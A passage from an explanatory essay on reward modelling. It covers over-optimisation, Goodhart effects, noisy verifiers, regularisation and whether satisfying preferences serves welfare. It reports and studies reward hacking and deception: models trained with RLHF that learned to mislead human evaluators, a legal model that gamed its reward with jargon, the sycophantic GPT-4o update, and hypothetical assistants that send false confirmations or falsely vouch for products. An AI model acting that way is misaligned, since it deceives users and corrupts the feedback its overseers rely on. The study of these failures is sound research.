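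Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explained in 2024 why the true reward can rise before it falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Every reward function therefore defines a direction in which the return increases fastest.

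The possible policies form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Inside it, training can move the policy straight in the learned reward's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true return rises too. When the policy reaches a flat side, it can only move along that side, and the move that most increases the learned reward may lower the true one.

In Gans's example, the shape is a triangle with the responses A, B and C at its corners. Training first moves the policy away from B. Once the probability of B is close to zero, the policy is next to the edge between A and C and moves along that edge towards C.

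Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. If a developer knows the largest possible angle between the learned and true rewards, they can stop training before the true return could start to fall. The guarantee applies to decision processes with finitely many states and actions. However, the rule may stop training much too early, and the angle is hard to know because measuring it would require knowing the true reward.

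### A low average error can hide a large loss

The earlier bound of 2ε / (1 − γ) on Ana's loss depends on the reward model's largest error, but a developer measures its average error on test data. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues studied what guarantees follow from that average.

Suppose one option appears once in every 10,000 examples. It is worth nothing, but the reward model scores it 10. The model is right about everything else, including the best option, which is worth 8. Its average error is 0.001, yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always picks the worthless option and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 8.

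If the test data covers every option, a low enough average error guarantees that the error on each option is small. Here the rarest option makes up 1/10,000 of the data, so no error can be more than 10,000 times the average. To be sure that no error exceeds 0.1, the developer needs an average error below 0.00001. But Fluri and colleagues also show that for any average error, however small, some realistic distributions of test data allow a large loss. They find similar problems when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

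There are 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so most will never appear in any test set. Developers therefore cannot obtain a guarantee of this kind for language models unless they can assume something about how errors on familiar responses relate to errors on unfamiliar ones.

### The curves measured in 2023

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI published the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2023. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward, because asking people to judge responses throughout training would have been expensive. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's labels on pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

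They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was **best-of-*n***, which writes *n* responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-*n*: *d* (*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

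The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the methods and between reward models. In both formulas, *a* describes the initial gain and *b* describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gain falls to zero when *d* reaches 5.

Larger reward models and more data generally gave a higher peak in the true reward, but the 2023 experiments didn't produce a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues note that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model.

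### How much improvement the data can support

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a formula in September 2026. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log *M* or *K*. More precisely, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } )

σ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution and that each response's quality is independent of the others.

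The two limits have a simple explanation. The best of *n* draws from a normal distribution is, for large *n*, about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average. A KL divergence of *K* allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of *e*ᴷ responses, so the gain is about √(2*K*) standard deviations. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and the data contains no information about the quality of the rest.

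The formula implies that the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If σ and *p* are both 1 and the KL limit is loose, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.77. Using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000) raises the maximum by 37%, to 5.16.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and fitted models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to its choices. They increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each model reached with best-of-*n*. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on √*M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so this test couldn't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. For the larger models, √(log *M*) fitted better. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, though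 the fit was slightly worse.

The proof explains why gains run out more fully than it explains why they turn into losses. To show that the predicted growth is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected true quality given all the data. Its scores can be wrong, but not systematically, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are fitted differently and can systematically overrate some responses, as in Gans's example.

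A developer also can't use the formula to work out exactly when to stop. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit that grows like log(*pM*), but *p* is a simplification that nobody can easily measure. They tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, but didn't train any policies.

Both this study and the one from 2023 use a reward model's scores as the true reward. This makes the true reward easy to measure, but a small language model may be able to imitate a larger model's preferences more easily than a person's. If both models wrongly reward a confident tone, the experiment will count a more confident tone as an improvement. The studies are good evidence about what happens when one reward model imperfectly copies another, but weaker evidence about how far a system can be optimised on human feedback before the true reward falls.

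### Many wrong rewards can do little harm

Some experiments seem to show that reward errors hardly matter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained language models on coding problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. The models' scores stayed within about one point of those from training on uncorrupted results, even when up to 20% of the results were wrong.

Random errors of this kind mostly preserve the order of policies. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers with probability *t* and incorrect ones with probability *f*. A policy's average reward is then

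*f* + (*t* − *f*) × its true accuracy

If the verdicts mark 20% of correct answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers correct, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.6 × accuracy. A policy that is right 90% of the time averages 0.74, and one that is right half the time averages 0.50. The better policy still scores higher, although training may need more samples to detect the difference. Learning fails when *t* − *f* is zero, and training favours less accurate policies when it is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies this threshold by independently flipping the verdicts on answers to coding problems.

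The same random errors would make Gans's example safe. If a checker judged whether each response was acceptable and got 20% of its verdicts wrong, the average rewards for A, B and C would be 0.74, 0.56 and 0.44. Training would favour A however hard it optimised these averages. A reward that is wrong a fifth of the time can therefore be safer to optimise than one that picks the better response in 92% of pairs but whose mistakes all favour the same bad response.

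Errors in real judgements are often systematic. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that language models used as judges are sensitive to the order of answers and the wording of prompts, so their errors are neither uniform nor independent. It also cites a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who argue that noise harms training.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested real judges instead of artificial noise. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, with different language models as judges marking the answers against rubrics. Three costlier models then evaluated the results. On average, Gemma 4 26B came within one point out of 100 of the best judge in each test, and it cost 98.8% less to run than the costlier models.

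A judge's agreement with the expensive models didn't reliably predict how well training with it would go. On the medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but training with it led to a score of 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with LFM2 24B, a weak judge, ended up well below its starting score. So did an 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers, even though its agreement with the expensive models was fairly high.

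This is good evidence that developers don't always need an expensive judge. It is weaker evidence that training tolerates errors a policy can exploit, because Plesner and colleagues didn't specifically test for such errors. The evaluating models might also share some of the training judges' biases.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy, measured against known labels, fell as its proxy reward rose. Between steps 15 and 45 of GRPO training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a separate comparison on 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong during training and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The run shows that a policy can learn to sound more like a lawyer while its legal answers become less accurate, but a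 single run doesn't show how common such failures are.

Optimisation can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. Wahi reports that an automatic process revised a language model's instructions, and one revision made the model adopt a judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects didn't change.

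The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Independent errors mostly slow learning down, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. Before relying on a result about noisy rewards, a developer should therefore check whether the same kind of bad response would consistently get an undeserved reward.

### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In Gans's example, any β above about 0.035 avoids the decline. Similarly, Holmström and Milgrom argued that when important parts of an employee's job are hard to measure, weak incentives for the measurable parts may work better than strong ones.

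A KL penalty limits how much more common a response can become. For a reward of 0 or 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that the best policy can't make any output more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was originally. If a mistaken response starts with a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, it can become at most about 22,000 times as likely, which raises its probability to about 2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is nearly 500 million, so the penalty gives no useful protection against that response.

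The experimental results are less encouraging. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance from the starting model but didn't improve the gold reward. The penalty acted much like early stopping. In the legal experiment, accuracy fell while the recorded KL divergence was below 0.01. That figure may be an average per token, in which case the total for a whole answer would be much larger. Even so, a small recorded KL divergence doesn't prove that the optimisation is safe.

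The KL divergence can also stay small when the reward model greatly overrates a rare response. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10%, and the reward model overrates that response by 10. The average error rises from almost zero to 1, but the KL divergence is only about 1.06.

Another measure, the **χ² divergence**, reacts much more strongly to such changes:

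χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π(*y*)² / π_ref(*y*) − 1

In this example the χ² divergence is about 10,000. It also bounds the average error after training, which is at most the root-mean-square error before training multiplied by √(1 + χ²). Here that bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1, exactly the error that occurred. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that a χ² penalty provides guarantees that a KL penalty can't. These guarantees still depend on the reward model being accurate for the reference policy's responses, and a strict χ² limit will also block rare responses that are good.

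### Ensembles and pessimism

A developer can train several reward models and distrust the responses on which they disagree. Suppose a second reward model agrees with Gans's about A and B but scores C only 0.45. A developer who uses the lower of the two scores for each response will favour A, however strongly they optimise.

Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this kind of caution in a set-up similar to the 2023 one. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-*n*. With reinforcement learning, both methods worked when they added a small KL penalty. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes. If every reward model has learned to reward a confident tone, they will all give C the highest score.

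The general principle is **pessimism**, or scoring each option near the bottom of the range consistent with the evidence. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that, if the data covers the behaviour of a good policy, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The condition matters because a pessimistic agent avoids unfamiliar options, even excellent ones.

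*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies a similar idea within the Bellman equation. The method reduces a reward when several value estimates disagree or when annotators give different ratings. Singha proves that repeated Bellman updates still converge, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds and simulated robots. However, the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that large errors come with visible uncertainty, so it offers little protection when the value estimates and annotators all confidently make the same mistake.

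### Collecting fresh feedback

Fresh feedback can correct the mistakes that an ensemble's models share, if people recognise them. In Gans's example, C appears in about 4% of pairs drawn from the original model. After training with β = 0.01, it appears in about 41%, so people judging the new responses would soon notice that the reward model overrates it. The developer could then correct the scores and continue training from A.

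Collecting labels throughout training also kept Christiano and colleagues' *Pong* agent from learning only part of the game. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give theoretical support for the same approach, showing that a principal can do better by updating an incomplete reward as the agent acts. Ana could add health to the reward when she notices that her assistant has stopped buying vegetables.

This works only if the feedback arrives before the agent does serious harm. It also requires more human effort as agents take on longer tasks, because people have more to judge each time. And updating the reward model can create new mistakes for the policy to exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

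Fresh feedback is the only one of these remedies that adds information about what the principal wants, so it is probably the most important for an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. The others mainly limit the damage in the meantime. But if Ana would also prefer C because of its confident tone, asking her about it more often will only reinforce the reward model's ranking of C as best.

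## Why a principal's choices and a principal's welfare can differ

Suppose a reward model makes no errors at all and predicts every judgement Ana would give. A policy that maximised its score would then get the best ratings from Ana that any policy could. To conclude that the policy also serves her welfare, we need four more premises:

1. Her judgements report her preferences.
2. She knows enough to judge.
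3. Her preferences are stable, and the agent doesn't shape them.
4. Satisfying her preferences is good for her.

Any of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold. None of them depends on the reward model's accuracy, so fitting the model to more of the same judgements doesn't make them any truer.

### Whether judgements report preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually ask labellers how well a response meets some standard, such as following the instructions or avoiding harm. A labeller can call one response more harmless and still find it useless, so her answer doesn't show which response she would want for herself.

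People also choose differently depending on whether the same decision is presented as a chance of gain or a risk of loss, a well-known finding that Benthall and Shekman cite. Suppose a delivery costs £10 on Friday and £7 on Tuesday. Ana may choose Friday if the shop advertises a £3 discount for Tuesday, but Tuesday if it advertises a £3 surcharge for Friday. A perfect reward model would predict both choices, but no fixed preference between the two deliveries explains them.

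Defenders of the method can reply that these are faults of bad questionnaires. Developers can ask the same thing in several ways and give people a reason to answer accurately, which survey researchers have found to matter. Defenders can also reply that a narrow judgement is sometimes what the developer needs, since an assistant's job includes following instructions. Both replies are fair, but if the score measures how well an assistant meets a standard, someone still has to show that meeting the standard is good for Ana.

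### Whether the principal knows enough to judge

Ana may prefer a report because she mistakenly believes it is correct. Suppose one assistant gets 70% of its reports right. Ana approves 90% of the correct reports and 30% of the wrong ones, so her overall approval rate is 0.63 + 0.09 = 72%. Another assistant gets only 60% right but writes so persuasively that she approves 70% of its wrong reports, along with 90% of its correct ones. Her approval rate is then 0.54 + 0.28 = 82%. A reward model that predicts her approval perfectly will give the second assistant a higher average score.

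In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reward training has this effect on real people. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from before or after reward training. Correct judgments earned them more money.

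After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The main reason was that they accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
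| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting themselves when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the tests evaluators wrote to check it.

Three minutes may be too little time to check a claim about a long passage. The evaluators probably lacked time more than ability, since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. But the first reward model in the table had learned from evaluators with no time limit, and models trained on it misled people about as much as models trained on the second. Models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the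 problem. The models were all far weaker than those of 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact rates.

Even unlimited time doesn't help if the evidence is hidden. Suppose Ana's assistant manages to book a restaurant 80% of the time. She gives 8 for a confirmed booking and 3 for an honest report of failure, so an honest assistant averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. An assistant that always sends her a confirmation, even when the booking failed, averages 8 as long as she rates it before she gets to the restaurant. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 theoretical study by Leon Lang and colleagues for the conclusion that feedback from people who can't fully observe an assistant's actions could teach it to deceive them.

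### Feedback after the consequences

Ana would give the false confirmation a much lower rating after standing outside the restaurant. Liang and colleagues propose collecting feedback at that later point, or simulating the later events so the rater can consider them.

Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping assistant that can see product details the customer can't. They score a purchase as −1 if it fails the customer's requirement. If it meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose Ana needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. If she pays £1,000 for one when the cheapest costs £800, the score is 0.8.

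Suppose a principal is considering a £1,000 television. Buying it is worth 0.8 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, so she expects buying it to be worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1. If the assistant falsely assures her that it has 8K, and her confidence rises to 90%, she expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. She leaves the conversation pleased, but the purchase is actually worth −1. Immediate feedback rewards the assistant for raising her expectations, whether or not they are accurate.

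In the proposed method, another model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the evaluator gives feedback only after that. The simulation can be wrong, but the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims about the product, as long as the simulating model works out the facts without relying on the conversation.

Liang and colleagues trained assistants with each kind of feedback and tested them on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two assistants and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant straight away, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

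| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback did worse than they would have by buying nothing.

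This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal, but the setting made the problem unusually easy. A large language model played the customer and supplied all the training feedback. The participants weren't spending their own money, and whether a purchase had failed depended on a single fact. Simulating whether a career change will suit Ana in ten years is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences may need other methods. Hindsight also doesn't help a person whose standards have changed by the time she looks back.

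### When the agent changes the person

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such responses could change what a user wanted to do next, as well as earn a misleadingly high rating.

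In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Adding a useful signal to a reward can make it favour a flattering reply over a candid one. Suppose the main signal gives the candid reply 6 and the flattering one 4, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the candid reply scores higher, by 5.9 to 4.4. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 6 to 5.5. The ranking changes once the weight rises above 40%, although neither signal has become less accurate.

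*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but favourable user trials persuaded OpenAI to launch it. This is one company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of other changes. It still shows that a large developer can release a model partly because users approve of it, then withdraw it within days.

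Users' preferences also helped correct the flattery, since users complained and OpenAI listened. That is a good reason to keep asking people what they think after they have lived with a system for a while. But users were able to complain because the flattery was obvious. If they like subtler flattery, a reward model that scores it highly isn't making an error about their preferences.

An agent can also change its principal's tastes slowly enough that she never objects. Suppose Ana rates a home-cooked dinner 6 and a ready meal 5. After four weeks of ready meals, she would get used to the salt and rate them 9. With one rating a week and γ at 0.9, cooking forever has a return of 60. Switching to ready meals has a return of 17.2 for the first four weeks and 59.0 after that, for a total of 76.2. By the tastes Ana started with, ready meals forever are worth only 50. An assistant that maximises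 her future ratings will therefore change her tastes, without any error in the reward model. (Whether an agent would also influence the process that teaches it her preferences is a question for the next section.)

Good teachers and friends change what we want, so refusing to influence anyone isn't a solution. Ana might ask an assistant to help her learn to like opera. Tan and colleagues distinguish changes that come from learning facts from deeper changes in what a person values. In the first case, an assistant can aim for what the person would want if she were better informed. In the second, neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. Following the old ones would stop Ana from growing, and following the new ones would reward an assistant for manipulating her. Averaging the two requires someone to decide how much each counts. Tan and colleagues cite work that tries to separate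 legitimate from illegitimate influence, but concede that nobody has an obvious way to do it.

### Choices that change with the calendar

Preferences can be unstable even when nobody influences them. Suppose Ana can have crisps on Friday, which are worth 6 to her as she eats them, or fruit, which is worth 10 but only because of how she feels on Sunday. Under hyperbolic discounting, she multiplies the value of something *D* days away by

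1 / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures her impatience. With *k* at 0.5, her choice depends on when she makes it:

| When she chooses | Value of crisps | Value of fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before Friday | 6 / 6 = 1.00 | 10 / 7 = 1.43 | Fruit |
| One day before | 6 / 1.5 = 4.00 | 10 / 2.5 = 4.00 | Either |
| On Friday | 6 / 1 = 6.00 | 10 / 2 = 5.00 | Crisps |

As with the earlier choice between £100 and £110, no constant γ fits both choices. The fruit's benefit always comes two days after that of the crisps, so choosing crisps on Friday requires 10γ² < 6, while choosing fruit ten days earlier requires 10γ² > 6.

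An algorithm that assumes a constant γ will still fit one. It will infer that Ana is impatient if it learns mostly from her impulse purchases, and patient if it learns mostly from orders she places in advance. Benthall and Shekman warn that a discount factor fitted to someone's choices may therefore reflect the method more than what she values.

Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a company with fiduciary duties over people's data may be obliged to correct such inconsistencies, and even to be more patient than the people it serves. There is a reasonable case for the assistant to be more patient than Ana. She wants the crisps only on Friday and just before it. At every earlier point she prefers the fruit, and on Sunday she would probably be glad to have had it.

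But Friday is when Ana eats, and someone who always overrules her at such moments could leave her eating only fruit and never having a treat. A patient assistant might also tell a woman of 85 to put off a holiday so that her savings can grow. It is safer for the assistant to help Ana carry out her own plans. It could ask her ten days ahead whether she wants it to refuse changes on the day, and how she could get out of the arrangement if something came up. That way, Ana decides how patient to be, although the assistant still has to decide when to ask her.

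### Whether satisfying a preference is good for someone

Even if Ana's preferences are sincere, well informed, stable and her own, some of them aren't about her. She wants a hiker she read about in the news to be found alive. If rescuers find him alive and she never hears of it, they have satisfied her preference, but it is hard to see how her life has gone better. Tan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgements of what is best overall, including what is best for others or morally right. A person's feedback can mix the two, and a reward model trained only on the resulting choice can't distinguish them.

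People's preferences about their own lives can also be a poor guide to their welfare. Suppose Ana's mother has been housebound for so long that she no longer wants to go out, even though she knows help is available. An assistant that gives her what she wants will find her more television programmes. Tan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who have argued that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. If Ana's mother has done this, satisfying her preferences may make being housebound more bearable without helping her get out.

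Many economists and philosophers would answer that welfare is still the satisfaction of preferences, but only of those about the person's own life that she would keep after careful thought. The mother might want to go out again if she reflected on how her wishes had shrunk. This view avoids most of the counterexamples, but it gives little support to ordinary reward modelling, which learns from what people approve of now, usually after very little thought. It also leaves open what to do if the mother thinks it over and still prefers television.

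### Obeying instructions or serving interests

Human advisers and carers have faced similar choices for centuries. Benthall and Shekman contrast two legal interpretations of a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the principal's directions, while the best-interests model gives the fiduciary more discretion to serve the principal. Legal scholars who want to apply these duties to online platforms have favoured the best-interests model because users can't understand the platforms well enough to give complete instructions or check that the company has followed them.

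The difference can be mild. If Ana tells her email provider to delete a message, a provider that simply obeys will destroy it at once, while one that serves her interests might keep a copy briefly in case she pressed the wrong button. Keeping a copy seems clearly better for most people, although it could be worse for someone who is deleting a message because she's afraid of a person with access to her account.

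The two models differ more when a company profits from what people choose. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company facing a lawsuit because its service is addictive. The company argues that people's heavy use shows the service is in their interests. A court that consulted research on addiction and well-being could find the company negligent, even if it had predicted its users' behaviour perfectly. Users' consent wouldn't settle the matter either, since a fiduciary has to make sure that consenting is in the person's interests.

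The law sometimes sets one standard for everyone, so that an adviser doesn't have to work out each person's interests. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, trustees in many American states must follow established methods of balancing risk and return. The rule protects people from reckless trustees, but it doesn't necessarily require a trustee to sell shares in companies that a beneficiary objects to on political grounds. The beneficiary may think that the trustee has misunderstood her interests, and she may well be right.

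### Three imperfect kinds of evidence

Without a legal standard, an agent that is supposed to serve Ana's interests has to learn what they are. Benthall and Shekman describe three sources of evidence:

| Evidence | What an assistant might learn about Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | She buys crisps every Friday | People often want a fiduciary because they can't act in their own best interests |
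| Stated preferences | She says she wants to eat less salt | Answers change with the wording and may be inconsistent |
| Measured well-being | She reports how often she feels well, and her doctor records her blood pressure | Many things besides the assistant affect the results |

The third source comes closest to welfare, but it is very noisy. Suppose a better grocery assistant raises people's average well-being by 0.1 on a ten-point scale, while individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. A trial comparing two assistants would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could run such a trial, but it would show only which assistant is better on average. Ana's own scores would provide almost no evidence of which was better for her. The choice of questions also matters, since a survey limited to pleasant feelings will miss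 the satisfaction of doing something difficult.

Benthall and Shekman recommend combining the sources, which makes sense because their weaknesses differ. If Ana buys crisps, enjoys them, never says she wants to stop and stays healthy, the assistant has little reason to interfere. If she buys them, says she wishes she didn't and feels worse afterwards, it has good grounds for offering help. It is harder to know what to do when the sources disagree and Ana hasn't said which one to trust. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each source, however much data is available.

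### The case against starting from preferences

Tan and colleagues think the problem comes from treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. People usually form preferences by applying richer ideas, such as freshness, honesty or health, and deciding how to trade them off. If Ana prefers one fishmonger because his fish is fresh, she'll want to switch when the quality drops. An assistant that has learned only that she prefers that shop may keep ordering from it. A reward model could learn the connection with freshness from enough varied examples, but the method doesn't require it to learn her reasons.

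They propose a different target. An AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. On their account, a good assistant:

- admits that it may not know what the person values
- helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer
- can put the person's deeper values ahead of an immediate request
- lets those values develop without manipulating them
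- respects other people's values, and may refuse to help harm them

Tan and colleagues still accept reward models for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade off cost, quality and time. They also argue that developers already do roughly what the paper proposes, since labellers mostly judge responses against standards such as helpfulness. On this view, the judgements are evidence about a standard, and it is a mistake to describe them as the user's own preferences.

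This is a better description of how developers train chatbots, and it explains why an assistant shouldn't simply maximise approval. But it still partly depends on the four premises. Developers have to learn from people's judgements whether a reply was honest or respected someone's autonomy, and a persuasive model can mislead those people, as it did Wen and colleagues' evaluators. The ideal also leaves a lot to interpretation, since an assistant that puts Ana's deeper values ahead of her request for crisps has to be right about what those values are.

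### Who else should decide

The strongest defence of relying on preferences is practical. Ana makes mistakes about her own good, but she knows a great deal about her life that nobody else does, and she has to live with the results. Evidence that she can be misled doesn't show that someone else would choose better. A company that decides for her has its own interests and may find it convenient to believe that what is profitable is also good for her.

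The danger grows with the number of people affected. A doctor who misjudges what is good for patients affects only the people she treats. In 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI admitted that a single default personality couldn't suit every preference. A single theory of the good life would suit them even less. Tan and colleagues, who share part of this worry, want everyone with a stake in a system to help set its standards. They warn that one powerful AI optimising for all of humanity could end up imposing its creators' values. Agreement among the people affected would be fairer than a company's decision, but a majority can also be wrong about what is good for Ana.

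People often let others who know more decide for them, even when those others don't fully share their values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when this is rational. Suppose a good investment earns Ana £500 and a bad one loses her £100. She picks well half the time, so her expected gain is £200. An adviser who picks well 90% of the time would earn her £440 on average, or £340 after a £100 fee, which she would rather not pay. She should hire the adviser to choose her investments, but it doesn't follow that she should let the adviser make other decisions for her, such as where she lives.

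Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational to delegate *every* decision only if, roughly speaking, the principal would agree with the agent's preferences once she knew how it makes its choices. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. They measure the results by the principal's own utility, so their analysis can't show that her utility matches her welfare. It does give reason to let her decide what to delegate, and to be wary of an agent that serves her well in one area and then asks for control over the rest.

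Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good, and an assistant can do a lot for Ana without it. Telling her that the television doesn't have 8K gives her better information and leaves the decision to her. Refusing a last-minute order of crisps because she told it last week to do so is more intrusive, but it follows her instruction. If she had never asked for such a rule and still wanted crisps every Friday, knowing what they do to her health, the assistant could reasonably mention its concern once, and should then order them.

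## Whether the trained agent treats the reward as a signal, a goal or evidence

Even a reward model that captured Ana's welfare perfectly wouldn't settle how her assistant behaves, because that also depends on how the assistant uses the score. The score can play three roles:

- **A signal:** training uses the score to change the policy, and the finished assistant never sees it.
- **A goal:** the assistant scores each plan it considers and picks the plan with the highest total.
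- **Evidence:** the assistant treats the score as a clue to what Ana wants, and allows for the clue being misleading.

### A signal that training discards

Developers of language models mostly use the reward as a signal, through methods such as PPO and GRPO. Everitt and colleagues point out that after training, the policy is fixed and receives no reward. They suggest that we can still predict its behaviour by treating it as if it were maximising the reward it had during training.

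Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is often a bad prediction. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Ordinary training needn't produce such an agent, for three reasons:

1. Reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. If the robot's network was recognising rubbish and steering its arm, the reward strengthens those processes. It strengthens reasoning about the button only if such reasoning was already there and contributed to the action.
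2. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the person presses the button exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, a robot that aims to bin rubbish scores as well as one that aims at the reward.
3. A robot that already aims to clear up rubbish has a reason not to press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

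A policy-gradient method learns only from what the agent tries, so it may never find the policy that the Bellman equation defines as optimal. In an earlier example, the best policy for a flawed reward model was to head for a worthless state ten steps away that scored 100. Value iteration finds that policy because it considers every action in every state. But if an untrained assistant takes each of the ten steps with a probability of 10%, it reaches that state once in 10 billion attempts on average, so policy-gradient training may never reinforce the journey.

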